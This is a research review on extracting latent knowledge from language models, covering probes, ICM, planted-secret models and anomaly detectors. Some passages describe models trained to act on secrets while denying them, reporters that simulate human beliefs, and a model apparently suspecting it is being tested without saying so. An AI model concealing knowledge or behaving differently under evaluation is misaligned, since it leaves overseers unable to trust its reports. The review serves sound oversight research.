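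The new method was about as accurate as CCS on datasets where CCS worked reliably. Its main advantage was on datasets where CCS failed, such as COPA. Each COPA question asks which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of another, such as whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. The method's top direction was right only 53 percent of the time. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme readings and found that this direction seemed to distinguish pleasant events from unpleasant ones. The second direction was right 70 percent of the time, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS probes.

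So researchers can use the ranked list to see that a dataset contains more than one feature that flips, but not to determine which feature is the truth. Schouten and Bloem identified the second direction by comparing it with the known answers, and a direction for what people believe would flip in the same way.

### A judgment that survives rewording

Even a probe trained on correct answers can pick up the question's wording along with the model's judgment. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on activations recorded just before a model answered "Is the proposed answer correct?" The probes had an average AUROC of 0.815, where 0.5 is guessing. When the question became "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", the average fell to 0.650.

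To separate the judgment from the way the model had to express it, Jang and colleagues recorded activations for the same input under different instructions and subtracted one set from the other. The differences lay mostly in a few directions, typically eight. When they removed these directions from the probe, its AUROC on the negated question rose to 0.802. For judging whether a response was safe, the same procedure raised the AUROC from 0.480 to 0.891. The researchers had used negated questions from the other tasks to find the directions, so the improvement on negated questions was not entirely a test on unfamiliar material.

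They also trained the probe on the model's yes-or-no answers instead of the correct ones. When the model contradicted itself after the negation, the corrected probe still predicted the model's original answer with an AUROC of 0.953. Pushing activations along the uncorrected probe's direction changed the models' answers in the expected way, while random directions had almost no effect. The models therefore appear to use at least some of this information.

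The method finds the directions to remove without any labels, but the probe still needs either correct answers or the model's own answers. The method works well against confusion over wording, but it would not detect a human simulator, because what a person would believe about the diamond also stays the same when the question is negated.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a different property. If a set of labels follows one concept that the model has already learned, the model should be able to predict each label from the others. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for the labels y₁, y₂, … that maximise

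U = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

P is the probability the pretrained model assigns to a label for the example xᵢ, and α sets the balance between the two parts. A contradiction might be two different answers to the same mathematics problem, both labelled true.

The search starts with a few randomly labelled examples, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labelled examples, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises. It occasionally keeps a change that lowers U, but less often as the search goes on. Wen and colleagues then train the model further on the resulting labels.

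Wen and colleagues' results are the best evidence that unsupervised methods can work. On mathematics problems and questions about common misconceptions, ICM did as well as training on the correct labels. On choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses, it clearly beat training on labels from crowdworkers. That comparison was not quite even, because each training label came from one person while the test labels were the majority vote of four. Wen and colleagues first suspected that the correct labels had leaked into the method, so they repeated the experiment with a file that contained no labels. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code and another model.

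They also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. According to another model's scores, it was about as good overall as one trained on professional human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding.

In one experiment directly relevant to the two reporters, the task was to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right 60 percent of the time, while ICM reached 80 percent, the same as training on the correct labels. A perfect simulation of human guesses would have scored about 60 percent, so ICM must have found something else. But the model had probably read many texts whose writers mention their gender, and could have learned from them how gender relates to writing style, whereas no text would reveal which camera recordings had fooled everybody.

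The method has a limit. Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun, but asked the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing connected the preference with what the model had learned about good poems.

The two parts of the score also do not single out truth. The rule for mathematics problems forbids labelling two different answers true, but it allows labelling every answer false, and such labels would be very easy to predict from one another. The search probably avoids this solution because of how it starts and proceeds. Labels that follow a popular belief, a political outlook or the judgment of a typical person could also be coherent. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which ICM and related methods succeed when the pretrained model already closely approximates the process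 that generated the data. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) points out that the usual training objective does not inherently favour truth, which fits the finding that language models repeat common human errors. These arguments suggest that ICM should work well where accurate texts have shaped the model's predictions, and worse where people are consistently wrong.

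### Tests on less convenient data

Most of these successes come from datasets where truth is prominent, true and false examples are about equally common, and every question has an answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets that lack one of these properties.

They compared CCS, PCA and bootstrapped prompting. In bootstrapped prompting, a model labels examples, then labels them again with its earlier labels included in the prompt. They used this method in place of ICM because earlier work had found it about as accurate and that it needed much less compute. They also tested easy-to-hard generalisation, the strategy that Christiano and colleagues had considered for the reporter. They trained a probe on labelled statements that one number is larger than another, then applied it to a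 harder task.

The table gives the main results. Canavan and colleagues ran the first six tests on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the seventh on both the 8- and 70-billion versions, and the last on the 70-billion version.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Mathematics, with a professor's answer in the prompt | Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy |
| Mathematics, with unusual punctuation in one solution | Most methods stayed within 5 points |
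| Mathematics, with one solution in another tense | Most methods stayed within 2 points |
| Is this political statement factually correct? | Most methods followed its political leaning more closely than its correctness |
| Is this comment sexually explicit? | Most methods followed its toxicity about as closely or more closely |
| Mathematics, with only correct solutions in training | CCS and PCA did much worse than with balanced data |
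| Computer commands, 99 or 100 percent of them safe in training | No method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, except easy-to-hard with the larger model (0.87) |
| Mathematics mixed with political opinions | All methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics |

The professor was right only half the time, so following him lowered accuracy. But no single prompt revealed this, and a professor's answer is normally good evidence about a mathematics problem. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore reflect a reasonable judgment by the model rather than a failure to extract that judgment. The political statements don't have this problem, because the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, which was uncorrelated with its political leaning.

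*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes such failures to the assumption that knowledge will be the most prominent difference left once normalisation has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No". It proposes grouping similar pairs and normalising each group separately. Canavan and colleagues tried this on the problems with the professor's answer and found no appreciable improvement.

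Unbalanced data cause trouble for a different reason. If every solution in the training set is correct, the version that ends in "True" is always the true one. Subtracting the average of each version then removes much of the difference between truth and falsehood along with the difference in wording. By the same reasoning, a training set with only wrong solutions should be just as harmful, but CCS and PCA did at least as well on it as on balanced data. This surprised Canavan and colleagues, and it suggests that the explanation for the trouble with all-correct data may be incomplete.

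The AUROC of 0.87 for computer commands is the best result for easy-to-hard generalisation. A probe trained only on comparisons of numbers could tell malicious sequences of commands from safe ones, and since it was not trained on the commands, their balance in the training set could not affect it. The same approach reached only 0.67 with the smaller model. The probe could also have picked up a difference in style, because a weaker language model had written at least one command in 58 percent of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones. Easy-to-hard generalisation assumes that the feature that separates true from false in the easy examples also does so in the hard ones. Both of Christiano and colleagues' reporters do so in the easy examples.

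For the mixture of mathematics and political opinions, a good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to wrong ones, and scores in between to opinions with no objective answer. Canavan and colleagues measured the share of the variance in scores that came from variation among the mathematics scores. This share is 50 percent if the mathematics and opinion scores have the same distribution, and close to 100 percent if all the opinions score near the middle. No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60 percent, although some ranked correct solutions above wrong ones with an AUROC of over 0.8. If the average scores are equal, a share below 60 percent means that the opinion scores had more than two-thirds of the variance of the mathematics scores. A user relying on confident scores would therefore have had little warning that a question had no objective answer.

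Canavan and colleagues also tried combining methods, but no method, alone or in combination, was reliable on any of the three challenges. One combination trained a probe on the CCS loss for the hard examples and on correct labels for the easy ones at the same time. Others were ensembles that added up the scores of 128 or 256 directions, which were either random or principal components. These ensembles either weighted each direction by its success on the easy examples or reversed it if it disagreed with the rest on most examples. On the political statements, only ensembles of principal components followed correctness more closely than political leaning. On the mixture of mathematics and opinions, an ensemble weighted by the easy examples was worse at ranking the mathematics solutions.

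Even these results somewhat overstate how well the unsupervised probes work, because Canavan and colleagues used correct answers to decide which end of each direction meant "true", and chose the layer where CCS did best on the unmodified mathematics problems. They could measure the failures only because they had the answers, which is also why some researchers choose the hidden knowledge themselves and train models to hold it. On a question that no person can answer, nobody could tell whether a probe had found the truth or the professor's opinion.

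## Practising on models whose hidden knowledge was planted

Researchers can train a model to hold a piece of knowledge that it doesn't state, then count how often an extraction method finds it. The planted fact serves the same purpose as the known force law in the physics experiments.

### Alice is right and Bob is wrong

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer yes-or-no questions correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt, and to make a systematic error on the same questions when the name is Bob. On addition problems, for example, the model with Bob in the prompt accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it calls 25 + 14 = 49 true and 25 + 14 = 39 false. They wrote 12 such datasets and fine-tuned eight language models on each, which gave 96 "quirky" models.

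Their main test imitates an overseer who can check only easy questions. They trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. During training, a probe could learn either "this answer is correct" or "the model will accept this answer", because the two always agree for Alice. They usually differ for Bob, so the test shows which one the probe learned.

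They scored each probe by the share of a gap that it recovered:

share = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's contexts, and the floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts. On average, the ceiling was 0.87, the floor was 0.53 and the best probe scored 0.79, recovering about three-quarters of the gap. When the method did not have to generalise from easy to hard questions, the best one recovered 89 percent of the gap.

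Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed what the model was about to answer. An overseer could not use results on Bob's questions to pick the right layer, so Mallen and colleagues propose choosing it from results on Alice's questions alone. They take the earliest layer where the probe's improvement over guessing is at least 95 percent of the best layer's.

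Contrast-consistent search did worse, recovering 54 percent of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15 percent when trained on all the questions, including Bob's. This is a problem for a method whose main advantage is that it can learn from unlabelled questions. It was also sensitive to wording. For one model, Mistral 7B, varying the prompts cut the share of the gap it recovered from 67 percent to slightly below zero, while the best probe trained with labels fell only from 87 to 83 percent.

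The experiment is easier than the problem of the diamond in two ways. First, several of the prompts ask what Bob thinks, as in "Does Bob think that this city is in the Northern hemisphere?", and a model that reports Bob's mistaken belief isn't concealing anything. Second, ordinary texts are full of characters with mistaken beliefs, so it is useful for a language model to track the truth separately from what a character would say.

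Alice is right about hard questions as well as easy ones. The human simulator would be right only about easy questions, and neither character behaves like that. The results are therefore good evidence that a probe can avoid copying the model's output, but weak evidence that it would avoid copying people's mistakes. Adding a third character who is right only about easy questions would make the test much closer to the original problem.

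Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when a model's answer should not be trusted, without working out the right answer. They recorded the outputs of probes on every layer for Alice's easy questions, then flagged new questions whose outputs were far from the usual pattern. The best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. But on the three datasets where the models behaved much the same for both names, the various versions still scored between 0.69 and 0.90. The detector must therefore respond partly to something other than false answers, perhaps the name itself. Testing it on a new name whose owner always answers correctly would show how often it raises false alarms.

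### Models that act on a fact and deny it

Quirky models give wrong answers, but it is unclear whether they use the right ones for anything while they do so. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models that need their secret in order to behave as they do:

- One model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- Another follows an instruction that appears in the prompt in Base64, a standard way of encoding text, but will not reveal what the instruction is.
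- A third answers personal questions as if it knew whether the user is a man or a woman, but denies knowing this.

The secret word appears nowhere in the first model's training data, and nothing in the third model's data states the user's gender. Both models had to infer their secret from examples that fit it.

Before testing any extraction methods, Cywiński and colleagues checked that the models used their secrets. They asked the third model questions with two possible answers, where the right one depended on the user's gender, which the question did not reveal. On such tasks, the trained models did much better than untrained versions, and about as well as untrained versions that had the secret in their prompt.

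A smaller language model, the auditor, then tried to guess the secret. It received a conversation with the secret-keeping model and the output of an extraction method. In ordinary conversations, information from the activations raised the auditor's success rate in most settings. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues applied the same extraction methods to the original model, before it had learned the secret. The results generally did not help the auditor or even misled it. The exception was the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode.

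The results changed when the researchers asked the models for their secrets directly. Text-only methods, which controlled part of the conversation and had the model continue it, succeeded more than 90 percent of the time for the instruction and the user's gender. Methods that read activations also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not appear in its activations at that moment. For the secret word, all the methods mostly failed.

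The two figures above 90 percent are not equally impressive. An auditor who guesses the user's gender at random is right half the time. For the encoded instruction, the auditor had five guesses, and another language model scored how similar the best guess was to the real instruction. Guessing the instruction is harder, although the score gives credit for answers that are only close.

Because the text-based methods succeeded, these experiments also don't yet show a need to look inside the model. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a longer conversation might have been enough to uncover the secrets.

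### A model that always answers yes

A model can also fail to express knowledge that nobody trained it to hide. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The other half differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, such as an added "not". The model answered "yes" every time, yet a linear probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. They tested the probe on kinds of argument that were not in its training data.

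A probe could get some of these right without using logic, because a false conclusion may sound odd on its own. Villuri and colleagues therefore repeated the test without the premises, and again with premises from another problem.

| What the model read | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|
| The conclusion with its own premises | 0.962 |
| The conclusion alone | 0.817 |
| The conclusion with another problem's premises | 0.828 |

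Without the premises, the probe thus kept about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. This is not surprising, since 527 of the 600 invalid conclusions were made by reversing a statement, and a reversed statement is often implausible in itself. The best evidence of reasoning comes from conclusions in which two things swapped roles but the words stayed the same. For these, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and only 0.592 without them. The model does compute something about validity, but the headline figure of 0.964 overstates how much.

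Villuri and colleagues then looked for the point where the model loses the verdict. The model scores "yes" and "no" and chooses the answer with the higher score. The "yes" score minus the "no" score separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, without a probe. But this difference was always positive, so the model always answered "yes". Suppose the difference is 3.4 for a valid conclusion and 2.5 for an invalid one. Moving the cut-off from zero to about 2.9 separates them. A single cut-off chosen on other kinds of argument raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent.

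In larger models of the same family, the probe had hardly any advantage left.

| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in free text | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the yes-no difference | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The largest model's lower accuracy comes mainly from 113 replies that contained neither "yes" nor "no". Researchers who compared its probe only with its written answers would have greatly overestimated its hidden knowledge.

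The definition of use that applied to the pendulum requires an intervention, and Villuri and colleagues did not make one. Their other results still give qualified support to the view that the small model knows which conclusions are valid, even though it did not act on that knowledge with the original prompt. With four worked examples in the prompt, the same model answered about 81 percent of the questions correctly. The examples mostly moved the average difference close to zero and left the order of the conclusions largely unchanged, so they probably did not teach the model much logic. The model already had an ability that the original prompt kept it from showing. The energy in Liao and Cao's pendulum network, by contrast, had no apparent effect on the output in any circumstances.

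The probe didn't find a verdict in every task. In a second task, the model had to check where an ant ends up after several moves on a grid. The wrong endpoints were right answers to other problems, so no endpoint looked odd. On paths of four to six moves the probe scored 0.581, not far above guessing. On paths of two or three moves it scored 0.704, against 0.587 for the yes-no difference. These low scores make the high ones in the logic task more credible, because they show that the same procedure can score close to chance.

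### A verification stage that needs the answer

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, propose a separate stage for telling real knowledge from coincidence, and test it partly on quirky models. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder and select those that differ most between the correct answer and the wrong ones. Each feature then gets a causal score:

score = [P(y* | h + εv) − P(y* | h − εv)] / 2ε

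Here y* is the correct answer, h is the activations, v is the feature's direction and ε is a step of 0.1. If pushing the activations forwards along v gives the correct answer a probability of 0.42, and pushing them backwards gives 0.38, the score is 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2. Park and colleagues keep features that score above 0.15. They then push the activations along a weighted sum of these features and record the model's new answer.

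They define a false positive as a case where the model lacks the knowledge but the method reports it. The rate was 12.7 percent for the full method, 24.3 percent without the verification stage and 28.4 percent for an ordinary probe. Testing features by intervention is a sensible idea, and the middle figure suggests that it helps. (Park and colleagues describe the fall from 28.4 to 12.7 percent as a reduction of 34 percent, but it is 55 percent. The six accuracies in their main table also average 83.4 percent, not the 84.7 percent they report.)

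However, the formula contains the correct answer, so nobody could calculate the score for a question whose answer is unknown, the case the method is meant for. The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret, because Park and colleagues use the correct answer to build the direction and then count how often pushing along it produces that answer. Running the whole procedure with a wrong answer in place of y* would show whether it can "verify" and "elicit" falsehoods just as easily.

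The false-positive rate is also hard to calculate, because it requires wrong answers without latent knowledge and their definition leaves almost none. Under that definition, a model has latent knowledge of a fact if it answers wrongly but some direction in its activations ranks the correct answer above the others. With four possible answers and 4,096 activations, such a direction almost always exists, and so does one that ranks any chosen wrong answer first.

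Planted knowledge offers a better measure of false positives. Researchers could invent a few hundred facts, teach a model half of them, and count how often the method reports that the model knows the other half. Any such report would be false, because the model never had a chance to learn those facts.

### Putting activations into words

All of these methods look for the answer to a question chosen in advance. Newer methods train a language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences, so that a reader can notice something unexpected.

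In one approach, researchers run a model on a text, record its activations, and train a second model to answer questions about the text from the activations alone, using questions with known answers. Karvonen and colleagues call the second model an activation oracle, and found that first training it to reconstruct the surrounding text improves its answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the main limitation is that training needs cases where people know what the activations contain, so users have to hope that the oracle also works on cases where they don't.

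*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a variation that trains a second persona within the model, instead of a separate decoder, so that the persona has direct access to the model's internal states.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid the need for known answers by using two models. The first turns a vector of activations h into a written description z, and the second turns z back into activations, ĥ. Training minimizes the average squared distance between h and ĥ, so the description has to contain the information needed to rebuild h. Both models start as copies of the language model under study. The researchers first train them on summaries of text the language model has processed, then use reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

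They measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which works like R². It was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end. The final reconstructions therefore still missed 20 to 40% of the variance, so something a description doesn't mention may still be in the activations.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the description is true, either. Suppose a text mentions the Tudors, and the description wrongly says that it mentions Henry VIII. The name still points the second model towards sixteenth-century English royalty, so the error may do very little harm to the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions that named a particular king when the text had mentioned only a dynasty. Such invented details usually fit the general theme. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring words were more likely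 to be true.

They could expose these errors by comparing the descriptions with the text. That check doesn't work for the most important statements, which are about what the model is planning or suspects. To test one such statement, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a rhyme whose first line ends with "grab it". At the end of that line, the description already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and used the second model to turn both versions into activations. In about half the attempts, adding the difference between the two to the model's own activations made it rhyme with "mouse" or "house" instead.

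This shows that the edited direction affects the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the original description reported a plan. The line also mentioned a carrot, so the describing model, itself a language model, could have guessed "rabbit" without finding it in the activations. Pushing the activations towards "mouse" might also change the rhyme even if the model being described had not yet planned anything.

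The same doubt affects a more important use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that a model suspected it was being tested but did not say so. Their descriptions mentioned such suspicions more often for tests than for real conversations, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. But the same pattern would appear if the describing model merely recovered the prompt and itself classified the prompt as artificial.

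Any of these methods may simply repeat or interpret the prompt, since activations contain a great deal of information about the text the model has read. Researchers can test for this in two ways. They can give another language model only the prompt and ask it to write the same kind of description. If its descriptions are as accurate, the activations have added nothing. They can also use Cywiński and colleagues' control, which compares descriptions of the activations of a secret-keeping model and of the original model on the same prompt. Because the prompt is identical, a secret revealed only in the description for the first model must have come from the activations.

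The most convincing successes are those that led to evidence outside the model. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a non-native speaker of English. The researchers followed this lead and found faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. The data confirm the cause of the behaviour, whether or not the model believed this about the user. In another test, AI agents had to find what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents with access to the descriptions did better than agents without them, even when they could not see the data that had caused the problem.

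Simpler tools leave less room for invention. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present early results for a tool that uses one linear map per layer to turn activations into a list of words for concepts. A list of words can't contain an invented story, though some of the words may be irrelevant, and the tool filters out those that appear spurious. Such a filter might also remove a correct word that nobody expected.

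Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that monitoring a model's activations has become more urgent at Anthropic because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People may therefore learn less from what it writes. Lindsey counts improving, evaluating and deploying such monitoring methods among the urgent tasks. So far, descriptions in words have worked best as leads for researchers to confirm by other means.

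### Is planted knowledge easier to find?

The main objection to experiments with planted knowledge is that brief fine-tuning may store a fact more simply than ordinary training would. A method could then work on planted secrets but fail on knowledge the model learned in the ordinary way.

Cywiński and colleagues found direct evidence of this in their own work. In an earlier draft, they trained the secret-word and gender models without any unrelated conversations. This biased the activations towards the secret, which made methods that read activations unrealistically effective for the secret word. For the final version, they mixed in ten times as much unrelated material, and on direct questions the same methods then largely failed to find the word. An earlier study by Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, reported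 that such methods were effective at finding a secret word, but the same bias may explain some of that success. Even the improved models learned their secrets in a single round of fine-tuning, and Cywiński and colleagues expect secrets that arise during longer and more varied training to be more spread out and harder to find.

Mallen and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, but less strongly. They normally fine-tuned their models with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. When they trained all the weights instead, the share of the gap that the best probe recovered fell from 76 to 69 percent, and the average over all methods fell only from 56 to 53 percent. The heavier intervention thus made the truth slightly harder to recover.

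There is also evidence against the objection. Nobody planted the verdicts that Villuri and colleagues found in Qwen3-0.6B, or the faulty assumption about Russian speakers in Claude. Much of what the probes recovered from the quirky models, such as which hemisphere a city is in, probably came from ordinary training, and the fine-tuning mainly added Bob's errors. Planted secrets can even be unusually hard to extract, because researchers train the model not to reveal them. This training strongly suppressed the secret word itself, which is partly why text-based methods had trouble extracting it.

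The objection is therefore most serious for methods that read activations and have been tested only on narrowly fine-tuned models. Researchers could measure how serious it is by planting the same invented fact in three models in different ways. One model would learn it from a few hundred conversations, another from the same conversations mixed with a thousand times as much other material, and a third from passing mentions scattered through its original training data. Researchers would need to confirm that all three models use the fact equally well on a task that depends on it. If a method found the fact in the first model but not in the third, its success on planted secrets would be a poor guide to how it would do on real ones.

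## Judging an extraction when nobody can check the answer

Researchers who plant a fact in a model know what an extraction method should find, but an overseer with a question that no person can answer does not. Most of the tests used on physics networks need something this overseer lacks. The table lists what each kind of test requires and how much of the test can still be done when the answer is unknown.

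| Test | What it needs | When nobody knows the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training a probe, with controls | Correct labels and access to activations | Only possible on easier questions, in the hope that the probe carries over |
| Searching for a consistent direction | Pairs of opposite statements and access to activations | Still possible, but the direction may follow something other than truth |
| Putting a formula back into the network | A formula and access to the part it replaces | Still shows whether the formula matches the network |
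| Changing inputs so that a law and a shortcut disagree | A known law | Only possible with changes that cannot affect the answer, such as rewording |
| Editing activations | Access to activations and a prediction of the edit's effect | Still shows use |
| Retraining on a new task | Correct labels for the new task | Only possible if people can answer the new task |
| Planting knowledge | A fact that the researchers chose | Gives error rates for planted facts |
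| Comparing a new case with trusted ones | Cases known to be normal and access to activations | Can flag a case as unusual, but gives no answer |
| Proof, experiment or later events | Confirmation from outside the network | Settles the question once the confirmation arrives |

The tests that still work, apart from outside confirmation, compare the network with itself or with a proposed description of it. These tests can show that the description fits the network, but not that the extracted answer is true.

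### Why use does not establish truth

Suppose researchers find a direction in the activations of the system guarding the diamond. The activation along this direction is high whenever the reporter answers that the diamond is in the room. When the researchers lower it, the reporter answers that the diamond is gone, and random edits of the same size have no effect. This is good evidence that the answer depends on whatever the direction represents.

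Both reporters described by Christiano and colleagues could pass this test. The direct translator's answer depends on a representation of where the diamond is, and the human simulator's depends on a representation of what a person would conclude from the footage. Lowering the reading of either representation changes the answer that depends on it in the same way, so the test shows that a reporter uses a representation but not which of the two it uses.

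The reporters' answers differ only when people are wrong, and researchers can score those answers only if they eventually learn the truth. They could record a reporter's answers about the vault and open the vault a month later, or ask a model about a medical trial before the results come out. The model must have finished training before the truth became public, because otherwise the truth may be in its training data. Such tests also need many questions, because if people are right about 90 of 100 outcomes, only the other ten can distinguish the reporters, and the model may have no more information than people do about some of those.

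Researchers can partly test an extraction without knowing the true answer by changing what a person would see while leaving the fact alone. For instance, they can cover a camera that only watches the diamond. The direct translator's answer should stay the same because the diamond hasn't moved, while a simulator of someone watching the footage should become less certain. However, a simulator of a better-informed person, such as a guard standing in the vault, would also pass the test.

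### Four standards for beliefs

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for treating a representation in a language model as a belief. A representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: its readings are mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: its readings are consistent across negations, rewordings and logical combinations of statements.
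- Uniformity: the same representation, read in the same way, works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it as one would rely on a belief when producing its output.

Measuring accuracy requires labels, and reliable labels exist only for settled facts. Herrmann and Levinstein note that on such facts, truth coincides with other properties, such as being true and believed by most Westerners, or being true and easy to verify online. Their earlier work showed that such a coincidence can easily go unnoticed. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes on statements without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, even after some training on other negations.

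Researchers can measure coherence without any labels. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be even or odd, so a model's probabilities for the two should add up to 1. But coherence can't distinguish truth from the many other properties that are also coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein again give the example of what most Westerners believe.

Testing combinations of statements could detect a representation of majority opinion. Suppose a third of people believe both A and B, a third believe only A, and a third believe only B. Two-thirds believe each statement, but only one-third believe "A and B", so the representation would label each statement as true and their combination as false. Contrast-consistent search would miss this inconsistency because it only checks a statement against its negation. But a human simulator could represent the beliefs of just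 one consistent person, and even a test with combinations would not detect that.

To measure uniformity, researchers need labels in at least two subjects. A high score is a reason to trust the same reading in a third subject where the answers are unknown, but researchers cannot confirm that it works there. Herrmann and Levinstein also cite evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction separating true from false could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

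Testing whether a model uses a representation requires no labels, but it does require a prediction of what the model would do with a different belief. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a user going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If the model normally recommends the umbrella, pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false should make it recommend the newspaper instead. This prediction assumes that the model's goal is to help the user. A model whose goal is to deceive the user also benefits from true beliefs, but will give different answers. And a model that recommends whatever most people would consider sensible could pass the test even if the representation tracks popular opinion about umbrellas rather than the truth.

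### Looking for an unusual reason

Probes and reporters try to translate a network's knowledge into an answer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the diamond problem, later proposed a way to avoid this translation. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) starts with situations in which researchers are sure that nobody has tampered with the cameras, and looks for the reason the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera. In a new situation, researchers then need to determine only whether the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera for the same reason.

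Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The picture stays the same because the fake looks like the diamond, rather than because the diamond is still there. If the predictor represents the swap, it arrives at the same picture by a different computation, and a detector could flag the case without anyone knowing how the predictor represents diamonds. Unlike ordinary outlier detection, which looks for strange inputs, this method looks for inputs that the network processes in an unusual way, even if they look ordinary.

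A behaviour can have several reasons, and researchers may not know which ones are harmless. ARC therefore suggests choosing a small fraction ε, larger than the fraction of the trusted behaviour that tampering could explain. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the trusted behaviour counts as plausibly good. The detector flags a new case if even one plausibly good set fails to explain it.

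Suppose, as an invented example, that the diamond appears on camera for one of three reasons. In 97 percent of trusted cases nobody touched it, in 2.5 percent guards stopped a thief, and in 0.5 percent a faulty camera repeated an old picture. With ε at 1 percent, a plausibly good set can leave out only the faulty camera, so the detector flags new cases that depend on a repeated picture. With ε at 3 percent, a set can also leave out the guards, so the detector also flags new cases that depend on guards stopping a thief.

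ARC describes a more serious form of this problem. If the trusted data contain no attempted thefts, an AI system that stops a thief in a clever new way will keep the diamond on camera for an unusual reason, and the detector may treat this as tampering. ARC's tentative remedy uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, and looks for the earliest point where the causes of their readings meet. That point is the diamond being safe when nobody tries to steal it or when the system stops a thief, but not when a thief tampers with each sensor separately.

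Any of this requires a precise definition of a "reason", which ARC did not have in 2022. In 2026 a researcher at ARC wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that work on it was mostly on hold. He lists the idea as an optional part of ARC's plan.

Detectors that researchers can build today use statistics instead of reasons. One common score is the Mahalanobis distance,

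d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where h is the vector of activations for a new case, μ is the average over the trusted cases and Σ describes how the activations normally vary together. A departure counts for more in a direction along which trusted activations hardly vary.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested many such detectors on models that answer correctly for Alice and make systematic errors for Bob. In the original experiments by Mallen and colleagues, a detector could do well just by detecting that the name was not Alice. Johnston and colleagues replaced each name with a set of 16, and used different names for the trusted and test questions. With one of their standard detectors, this made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task except modular addition, so the earlier success probably depended partly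 on the names.

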